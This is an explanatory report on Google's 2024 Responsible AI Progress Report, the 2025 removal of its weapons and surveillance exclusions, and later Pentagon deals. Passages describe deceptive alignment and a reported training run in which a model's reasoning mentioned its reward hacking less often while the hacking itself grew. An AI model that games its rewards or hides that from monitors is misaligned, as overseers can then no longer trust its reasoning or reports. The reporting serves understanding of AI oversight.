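# Google's 2024 Responsible AI Progress Report and the Revised AI Principles

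## Background: Project Maven, the 2018 AI Principles and the annual reports

Google's AI Principles are the rules the company says it follows when it develops and deploys artificial intelligence. Google first issued them in June 2018, and since 2019 it has published a yearly report on how it applies them. The sixth report, the *Responsible AI Progress Report*, came out on 4 February 2025 and covers 2024. On the same day, Google replaced the 2018 principles with a version that no longer ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The 2018 commitments grew out of a dispute over a military contract.

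### Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the department had asked bidders for machine-learning software to help its analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones and target bombing strikes against the Islamic State more accurately. Google won a contract in September 2017 and held it through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement that hid Google's involvement until Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018. Google executives played the deal down as worth only $9 million, but according to The Intercept, the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

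In April, Google employees wrote in a letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it adopt and enforce a public policy against ever building warfare technology. The letter appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). More than 4,000 employees signed it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

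On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google therefore completed the 18 months of work it had agreed to. It did not promise at that point to refuse other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was already pursuing a much larger one. Google met the staff's second demand, for a written policy, within a week, though it chose the policy's terms itself.

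### The text of June 2018

On 7 June Google announced seven principles, which it described as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products and affect its business decisions. Under these principles, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles.

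Under a separate heading, "AI applications we will not pursue", Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. This exclusion list covered:

1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm";
2. weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause injury to people or directly facilitate it;
3. technologies that collect or exploit information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
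4. technologies with a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The item on overall harm was hardly a prohibition, because it allowed projects with a material risk of harm if Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and applied appropriate safety constraints. The objective on social benefit contained almost the same rule, so the benefit-risk test that became central to the 2025 version already appeared twice in the original document. The items on weapons, surveillance and international law had no such clause and excluded any project they covered, however large its expected benefits.

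The scope of those items depended on their qualifiers. The principal purpose of a system that aims a gun is to injure people. Software that sorts drone images is harder to classify, because its maker can say that its purpose is analysis, even if officers then use the results to choose targets. The weapons item might not have stopped Maven, the contract that had caused the dispute. Kelleher (2018) raised this difficulty on the day of the announcement in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Google had not specified which weapons or whose norms it meant.

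Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School in New York, had co-written an academics' letter asking Google to stop developing military technology. He was more generous about the weapons pledge, which he called "really strong". But he thought the surveillance pledge left too much wiggle room because standards differ so much around the world: "Who and what dictates the norm?" He made these remarks to Business Insider, and they appear in *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, a page of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

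Google also said it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more such work. The exclusion list restricted only what Google would build and deploy, so it ruled out no customers. The company and many of its protesting employees disagreed on this point from the start.

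### Internal reviews and the Pentagon cloud bid

By December 2018 Google had set up a formal process to review new "projects, products and deals" against the principles and had completed more than 100 reviews, VentureBeat reported. An internal responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and human rights specialists, did the daily work. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular cases, and a council of senior executives decided the most difficult ones, including those that affected several products, according to 9to5Google.

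The principles led Google early on to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service that outside developers could have built into their own products. Google cited this decision in 2020 as one the principles had guided, and in 2021 listed it among the "tough decisions" it had made despite potential business opportunities (Google, 2021).

The principles also figured in Google's decision in October 2018 to drop out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion, under which one company would store Pentagon data in its cloud for up to ten years. In a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said that Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract lay outside its current government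 certifications. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reported that Google also withdrew because it, like other bidders, disliked the single-vendor terms and wanted the Pentagon to split the contract. Detrick found the timing odd because bids were due four days later. Some observers asked why the same principles did not stop Dragonfly, a censored version of Google for China that the company was still working on.

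The JEDI withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the principles could keep Google from winning a contract, since Google lacked some of the certifications and had ordinary commercial grounds to leave. Google was also still seeking defence work. Aileen Black, an executive director at the company, said in the same week that it was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon cloud contracts open to several vendors, as Edwards (2018) reported. Google's stated worry is still of some interest because the same problem came back in 2024. JEDI was a contract for general computing, and Google could not tell in advance what the customer would do with it.

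### What the annual reports contained

Google published the first of its yearly reports, the *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, in 2019. The company wrote that it had reviewed hundreds of projects, and described three of them. One was a research paper on synthetic speech. Google researchers had found a way to train a speech system once and then adapt it to new voices with little extra data. The method could help people who had lost their voice, but it could also help someone impersonate another person or defeat a voice-activated lock. Reviewers judged the potential for misuse to be limited, because the method needed better recordings than one could collect from the internet and listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real speaker. They let the researchers publish the paper, but Google decided not to release the code or the models, citing the risk of overall harm.

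Most reviews seem to have ended this way. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the majority led to approval for launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. It defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to count the harm of *not* launching, for example when a diagnostic tool might reach patients who would otherwise go without. Some products met more resistance. LaMDA, an experimental conversation model, had gone through eleven reviews, and Google withheld its image generator Imagen from the public, partly because early tests showed a bias towards people with lighter skin.

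Also in 2022, Google came closest to answering Asaro's question about norms. The company conceded that there is often international disagreement about what counts as surveillance, and that "norms" can mean different things to different people. After a study with Business for Social Responsibility, a business and human rights organisation, it settled on four minimum conditions for acceptable use: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. It then piloted a procedure in which reviewers considered first the end use (targeted or mass surveillance, at home or in public), then the user (a government, a company, an individual), and then safeguards such as a contract term requiring the customer to blur faces.

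Google's example was Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images. Google said the new framework helped it explain how the dataset's social benefit outweighed the potential for harm. The surveillance item in the 2018 text did not include this benefit-risk test. A map of forests and farmland is a mild case, but it suggests that reviewers had begun to weigh benefits even under an item that Google had worded as a flat refusal.

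The fifth report, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), shows the format just before the change. It opens with the full text of the principles, including the exclusion list. The chapters that follow cover internal governance, research and tools, products, and policy work with governments and industry bodies. An appendix contains a "system card" for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which plainly describes its abilities, limits, training data and safeguards.

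The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, and most concerned adding generative models, which produce text or images, to products. Google wrote that it reviewed every generative AI project and paid particular attention to areas including health, finance, government-related work, and surveillance and biometrics. Google first checked a product's early design against existing law, emerging legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles. The team could then address any problem with a technical fix, such as a safety filter, or with a policy restriction. Before major launches, testers fed the system malicious or inadvertently harmful inputs to find its weaknesses.

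Google's reviewers approved Universal Dubbing for research and education only. The service translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match, which is useful for teaching but also for making convincing fakes. Research with the University of Arizona had found that non-native speakers learned English faster with such videos. As Google expanded the service, it limited access to authorised partners.

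Readers can learn something from such accounts about how reviewers reasoned, but less about how often they refused, since Google gave the total for 2023 without a breakdown by outcome. The three case studies in that year's report were all about consumer products: an app that describes images to blind people, AI answers in Search, and Bard. None concerned a military customer, although a military contract had led to the principles.

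In the 2023 text, Google followed the exclusion list with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." The June 2018 announcement lacked that sentence and had only a general statement that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

### DeepMind's own commitments

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise as a condition of the sale that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. The promise was much broader than the AI Principles, since it covered every military use and had no qualifier about principal purpose. It proved hard to maintain. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their technology, but the board met only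 once, and Google's AI Principles soon replaced it. In 2021 the leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy from Google. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

The other commitment was a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, presented it in July 2018, six weeks after Google announced its principles. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* records that DeepMind signed as an organisation and that its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed individually.

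The pledge did not allow signatories to weigh benefits, but its scope was narrow. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), written for the institute, explained that the organisers meant weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. They excluded the drones of the day, which humans controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could have worked on Maven without breaking the pledge.

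By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces as part of its cloud services. That April, TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with Israel's defence ministry, within a wider agreement with the Israeli government called Project Nimbus. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter to their leaders dated 16 May. They wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict. They asked the leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a body to keep such users out in future.

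The signatories argued that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the AI Principles. This is hard to defend under the 2018 wording, because Google had said openly that it would keep working with militaries, and TIME noted that the principles did not rule out selling AI to them. The employees wanted something closer to the 2014 promise. Their case was stronger on surveillance and the use of AI to choose targets. The letter linked to reports that the Israeli military was using AI for both in Gaza, and the signatories objected that Google's statements about Nimbus did not deny that its technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance.

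Google replied that Nimbus served government ministries on its commercial cloud, under its ordinary terms of service, and that the contract was not meant for highly sensitive, classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, Google could see little of what government customers did on its systems, which would make those terms hard to enforce. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, assured employees that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. Her assurance was consistent with the exclusion list, which Google removed eight months later. Three months after the letter, the company had met none of the demands in it, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

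## What the progress report claimed about Google's safety practice, and the evidence it gave

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is a 17-page account of how the company tests and releases its AI models and products. It is built around the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that sorts risk work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Google describes a fairly detailed process under these headings but gives much less information about the results. The report does not mention the DeepMind employees' letter or the military contracts behind it.

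### From policy to release

Suppose a team at Google wants to launch an app that turns written prompts into pictures. The first obligations come under "govern". The developers of the underlying model must filter its training data for quality, check that it follows Google's policies, and document how they trained it. The app has separate requirements, which depend on its intended users, planned capabilities and type of output. Because this app makes images, it needs a way to show where they came from, such as SynthID, an invisible Google DeepMind watermark that software can detect. An app open to minors may also need parental supervision. Content policies limit what the app may produce, for instance on suicide and child safety, and a Prohibited Use Policy limits what people may do with it. All these rules are subordinate to the AI Principles and their benefit-risk test.

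Teams "map" risks using a taxonomy that Google has compiled from its own research and consultation with outside experts. The taxonomy covers safety, privacy and security, along with problems such as unclear provenance. It helps teams work out which risks matter for a given launch and what might reduce them.

"Measure" includes red teaming, in which people attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team tries to get a product to produce harmful material before launch, while its AI Red Team imitates hackers. Google also invites outsiders to attack its systems at events such as the hacker conference DEF CON. Evaluations are more structured and mostly address risks that Google already knows about. Before launching Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, Google tested the model for self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself), offensive hacking, harm to children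 and persuasion. Further tests check whether a finished app follows the policies that apply to it. Google uses AI for part of this work. Models it calls "autoraters" judge outputs, and a model can write a large test set from a few expert examples. The report has no figures on how often the autoraters are wrong.

Executives with expertise in responsible AI then study the results, the safeguards and the remaining risks, and decide whether to launch. Google does not say what result would lead them to refuse.

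Under "manage", the team adds safeguards such as filters that block harmful outputs, standing instructions to the model, and further training. It then releases the product in stages. Google's example is NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant. The immediate team tested it first, followed by a wider group inside Google and then 50 outside testers, who kept diaries. Google then opened a waiting list for US users and later expanded access to more than 200 countries and territories. After a launch, staff monitor user feedback, repeat earlier tests, and check whether a fault in one product also appears in others.

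This order is sensible, and the stages limit how many people a mistake can reach. But Google does not identify any problem the testers found in NotebookLM or any specific change that followed, so readers cannot tell how much the stages helped.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

For its most capable models, Google has an additional protocol, the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind uses to detect and handle severe risks. The framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. Google introduced it in 2024 and published an update on the same day as the progress report. The launch post, Google's *Responsible AI*, lists three additions.

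The first is a set of security recommendations that identify where Google most needs to prevent exfiltration, the theft of a model. A thief who copied a model could run it without Google's filters or monitoring. The second is a procedure for deployment mitigations, which focuses on preventing misuse of critical capabilities in released systems. The last addresses "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. This is harder to test for than most risks in the ordinary launch process, because a system that works against its operators might also behave well during testing.

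Google cited this text as version 2.0 in its answers to a questionnaire for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, but has since replaced it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, describes a newer framework with a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in direct conversation. In November 2026 Google's policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, still directed readers to this "strengthened" version. Google may have changed the framework again by then, because its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has sections on a second type of threshold that the February report does not mention, abbreviated TCL, for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

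### Activity, attestations and outcomes

The 2025 report lists its headline results on a page titled "Summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date". Few are safety outcomes in the ordinary sense. The table sorts these results and the main results from later pages.

| What Google reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| More than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety | Activity |
| More than 150 exercises by the content red team | Activity |
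| 19,000 security professionals took a risk self-assessment | Activity, mostly about other organisations' systems |
| $120 million for AI education and training | Money committed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace | Outside attestation of process |
| "Mature" rating for Google Cloud AI | Outside attestation of process |
| Gemma's test results "within acceptable thresholds" | Safety outcome, no figures |
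| "Strong" result for a Gemma model on an outside benchmark | Safety outcome, no grade |

The activity counts show that Google puts people and money into this work, but they are hard to interpret beyond that. Google gives no period for the 300 papers or the 150 exercises, so readers cannot tell whether either number was rising. It also does not report what the exercises found, and the total counts an exercise that found nothing the same as one that exposed a serious flaw. The 19,000 security professionals filled in a questionnaire and received a list of risks relevant to their own organisations, which is useful to them but provides little information about Google's models.

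The attestations come from outside Google, so they are stronger evidence, but they cover less. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks, among other things, that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own performance. The "mature" rating concerns readiness for the same standard and for governance under the NIST framework. NIST did not award the rating; the announcement Google links to names Coalfire, a cybersecurity assessment company, as the evaluator.

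A company with no working process would presumably fail such an audit, and auditors can see internal records that the public cannot. But the standard doesn't limit how many harmful answers a chatbot may give, and a company can follow its procedures and still test for the wrong things or set its thresholds too leniently. The certificates Google lists also do not include Search, where Google had begun to place AI-written answers above the ordinary results.

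### AlphaFold 3 and Gemma

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024, predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. It could speed up drug discovery, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon. Google writes that it consulted more than 50 outside experts while developing AlphaFold, in fields including DNA synthesis, virology and national security. It then worked with external experts to assess the likelihood and impact of possible benefits and harms, and a council of senior internal experts reviewed the assessment.

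The assessors compared AlphaFold 3 with what scientists could already use, such as the Protein Data Bank (a public archive of molecular structures) and other AI tools for biology. This is the right comparison for a release decision, because the relevant risk is the one the new model adds. In the case study, Google does not say how large the experts thought the added risk was, whether they disagreed, or what it changed in response. It does say that it monitors the model's adoption and impact. Scientists can use most of AlphaFold 3's capabilities through a free Google server or through open code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Google can presumably see much more of how people use its server than of how they use downloaded copies.

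This difficulty is greater for Gemma, a family of open models that developers can download and adapt. Much of the "manage" stage depends on Google running the product itself. Once others have the weights, Google cannot filter every output or withdraw the model from everyone who has a copy, so safety depends more on the tests before release.

Google describes four groups of tests. People judged the models' responses to prompts about subjects such as child sexual abuse, harassment, violence and hate speech. Google used academic datasets to measure stereotypes and social bias. Automated tests checked whether the models had memorised training data, including personal information. Other tests examined dangerous capabilities, for instance in chemical and biological weapons. Google concluded that the results were "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies", but the report does not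 state the thresholds or the margin by which the models met them. Google wrote the policies, ran the internal tests and judged what was acceptable. The report refers readers to Gemma's model cards for an outline of the evaluations, but readers cannot check the conclusion from the report alone.

Google writes that "a Gemma model" achieved "strong external results" on AILuminate, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. It doesn't name the model or give its grade, although it points out that the benchmark assigns grades. AILuminate uses more than 24,000 prompts, some of them hidden from developers, to test how a chat model responds to users with malicious or vulnerable intent. Google is a founding member of MLCommons, although that does not make the benchmark unreliable.

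Even a high grade on AILuminate would not have shown how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), part of the university's annual AI Index, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model's safety performance fell when testers used jailbreaks. People who download an open model can keep trying jailbreaks for as long as they like.

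### What Google left out

The report gives no failure rates and no count of the launches that reviewers delayed or refused. Earlier editions also lacked a count of refusals, but Google at least described specific products in them that it had restricted or held back. The closest equivalent in 2025 is a remark that Google was releasing Gemini 2.0's new types of output gradually, through trusted testers and in selected countries.

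Google also left out its two best-known AI failures of 2024. In February, it suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after the app produced historically inaccurate ones, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. In May, some AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Search, included advice to put glue on pizza. Google said in its 2023 report that it reviewed every generative AI project, so both products had presumably been reviewed. They would have made better case studies than NotebookLM, because Google could have explained whether its testers had missed the faults or had found them and judged them minor, and how quickly its monitoring detected them.

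The progress report does not cover military uses of AI. It mentions governments as partners and regulators, and refers to Google's research on "government-backed threat actors" who try to misuse AI, but does not discuss governments that buy Google's AI for their armed forces. This omission was the main complaint in ZDNET's *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge* (2025), which described the report's contents as confined to the "somewhat walled garden of consumer AI". ZDNET found the omission notable because Google had just removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website.

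The description is slightly too broad, because AlphaFold 3 is a tool for scientists and the "mature" rating covers cloud services for businesses. But ZDNET's main criticism holds. Google calls the AI Principles "updated" and summarises their new themes, but does not say in the report that it removed the exclusion list. The 2023 edition had opened with the full text of the principles.

### Model cards and Gemini 2.5 Pro

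Google made one commitment in the report that outsiders could check within months. It wrote that it regularly publishes technical reports and model cards, including cards for its "most capable models". A model card is a short public document that describes a model's purpose, testing and limitations. Google researchers proposed the format in 2019, and the progress report reproduces their template, which has fields for test data, metrics and quantitative results. Google compares the cards to nutrition labels and says they can help policymakers assess a model's safety.

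Ten weeks later, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google did not publish information on the model's risks until weeks after releasing it. An AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises that Google and other companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

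Whether Google also broke a commitment it made in the progress report depends on how one reads the report. "Regularly" sets no deadline, so a late model card does not contradict the text. But Google lists model cards among the governance requirements for models, in a process it presents as a check before launch, and a late card is of limited use to people who have already used the model.

AI developers as a group also disclosed less in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. They disclosed least about training data, computing resources and what happens after a model's release. These averages do not show whether Google did better or worse than its competitors.

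### The 2026 report and the Gemini 4 Argon figures

The next progress report, from February 2026, is more specific about who does the safety checks. Google names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and outside evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to models. The content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, whereas the earlier report gave no period for its figure. The report also explains how Google limits an AI agent that acts on web pages in Chrome. A separate model can veto actions that do not match the user's intent, and the user must confirm payments.

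The report still gives few safety results. It says Gemini 3 made "specific gains" in resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), protecting against cyber misuse, and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but it gives no figures for these gains and describes no failures. It does refer readers to a separate report on how Google tested Gemini 3 against the Critical Capability Levels.

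The pages on AI's benefits are much more exact. Google writes that its flood forecasts helped more than 3,250 Nigerian households to evacuate and protect their belongings, with a 90% drop in food insecurity, and that its eye-disease model has supported nearly one million screenings. The company therefore publishes measured outcomes in these reports, but mostly for its products' benefits. This fits the definition of responsibility that Richardson and King (2026) gave when announcing the document in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, which includes giving people broad access to AI as well as preventing bad outputs. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* was more critical, describing Google as "just as focused on proselytising the benefits" as on mitigating harm.

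In October 2026 Google did publish figures for an unwelcome result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon safety report in which Google estimated the effect of training directly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google checked an existing small training run for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to collect the reward without doing the task properly. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch reward hacking.

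The model mentioned its hacks less often as training went on, according to figures Cheng quotes. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that training on the reasoning caused the change.

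Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The figures show why a statement that results are "within acceptable thresholds" means little without an account of what the developers measured. Google's disclosure is limited because the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Admitting this research error also did the company less harm than a similar account of Gemini's image generator or AI Overviews would have done.

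Google published these numbers in a safety report of more than 90 pages on a single model, with separate sections on outside testing and resistance to jailbreaks. Reports like this now contain much of the evidence that the annual reports lack, but they too can cover only what developers know how to measure. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

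## What changed in the AI Principles, and how the new rule has been applied

In February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and the exclusion list with three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Much of what the old objectives covered, such as safety testing, privacy and unfair bias, reappears in shorter form under the new headings, but the exclusion list is gone. The table shows the relevant parts of the 2018 text beside the 2025 version, Google's *AI Principles*.

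| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Excluded, unless benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Item removed; the benefit-risk test remains |
| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the "principal purpose or implementation" | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates "internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if a technology's purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
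| Benefit-risk test | In the objective on social benefit and the item on overall harm | Under "Bold innovation" |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors for judging likely uses | Only in the launch post |

The benefit-risk test barely changed. In 2018 Google promised to proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". In 2025 it wrote that the likely benefits should "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Both versions set the same threshold and leave Google to judge whether it has been met.

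The difference lies in the prohibitions that accompanied the test. Suppose Google's reviewers had concluded that guidance software for a missile would shorten a war and save more lives than it cost. The weapons item in the 2018 text would have made this conclusion irrelevant, but under the 2025 text it is a reason to go ahead. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". That is a fair description of the test, but not of the prohibitions.

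Google kept the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" when it revised its AI Principles. In 2018, Google ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened those principles. It now promises oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with them. This is broader in that it applies to all of Google's AI, not only to systems with an unlawful purpose. But it commits Google to a process, and reviewers can follow that process and still approve a project that contravenes the principles. The sentence containing the new commitment also lists "user goals" and "social responsibility" as things to align with, without ranking them, so Google gives no rule for cases such as an army whose goals may conflict with human rights law.

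The 2018 text also listed four factors for judging how people were likely to use a technology: its primary purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and the nature of Google's involvement. That involvement could be providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. None of these factors is in the 2025 principles, but Google said in the launch post that it would consider whether work required "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. It did not say whether bespoke work would count for or against a project, though the natural reading is that Google accepts more responsibility for what it builds to order.

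### How Google disclosed and explained the change

Google announced that it had revised the principles but did not say what it had removed. The launch post, by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, presents the three headings as an update and mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Google also put a note at the top of the original 2018 announcement. The note read "We've made updates to our AI Principles" and directed readers to the new page, Gizmodo reported.

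The Washington Post noticed the deletion the same day. An Internet Archive copy of the page still had the exclusion list on 30 January, according to TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the launch post. Google did not point out the difference itself, though anyone could see it by comparing the 2018 announcement with the new page.

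The first reason Manyika and Hassabis gave for updating the principles was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology. They wrote that it was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet, and that countless organisations and individuals now used it as a platform for their own applications. This makes a list of forbidden applications harder to enforce, because the supplier of a general model does not choose what customers do with it. But Google had already written in 2018 that "many technologies have multiple uses", and the weapons item covered only technology meant mainly for injury, so it never clearly applied to a general-purpose model.

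Their next reason was that common standards now existed. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had all published frameworks for safe AI, and Google had based its own progress report on the NIST framework. They added that experience, research and exchanges with other AI companies had deepened Google's understanding of the risks. Such frameworks can replace much of the old objectives' guidance on testing and governance. But they are a poor substitute for the exclusion list, since the NIST framework, for example, does not specify which weapons a company should refuse to build.

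Finally, they pointed to a "global competition" for AI leadership as geopolitics becomes more complex. They argued that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that share these values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

Only this last argument is directly relevant to weapons, and it is incomplete. It supports working with democratic governments and their armed forces, which the 2018 text already allowed. To justify removing the weapons item, Google would also have had to argue that democracies needed its help with weapons in particular. The argument is an even weaker explanation for removing the surveillance item, which excluded only surveillance that violated international norms.

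Manyika and Hassabis noted that Google's product policies and terms of use still prohibited some uses, and gave illegal use as their example. The Pentagon later wanted legality to be the limit in its AI contracts too.

### Gemini on classified networks

Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon is an amendment to an earlier contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each, according to the department's AI office (CDAO, 2025). That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work, and it remained the only one until ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

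Google said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini for classified work at the Top Secret tier, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Agreeing on terms of use was harder than providing the technology. A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Turner writes. Anthropic refused such terms without explicit restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

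Google signed the amendment with the Pentagon on 27 April. The detailed terms come from The Information, a technology news site, whose report other outlets repeated. The amendment allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Under another clause, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini to watch people in the US en masse or to run autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets, unless humans exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. Google has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The Jerusalem Post carried both passages in a Reuters story, which said Reuters could not verify the report.

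Google also has to help change the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms in its own Pentagon contract, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports.

The Information reported before the signing that Google itself had proposed the language on surveillance and autonomous weapons during the negotiations. The resulting clause is weak in several ways. Turner argues that "should not" is not binding, and without a veto, it is hard to see what Google could do if the Pentagon disregarded the clause. The condition about human oversight can be read as covering surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause accepts mass surveillance of Americans if a human supervises it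 appropriately. The clause also does not mention surveillance abroad.

There can be good reasons to adjust safety settings, since a filter designed for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal team. But the filters are also one of the few technical ways Google could hold its customer to the clause, especially on a classified network. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* explains that such networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot observe the queries, the answers or the decisions that follow.

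Google has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said the company had amended its contract and that the deal included API access, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google also told Axios that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. That commitment is close to the reported clause, but Google did not confirm the provisions on the veto or the safety settings in these statements.

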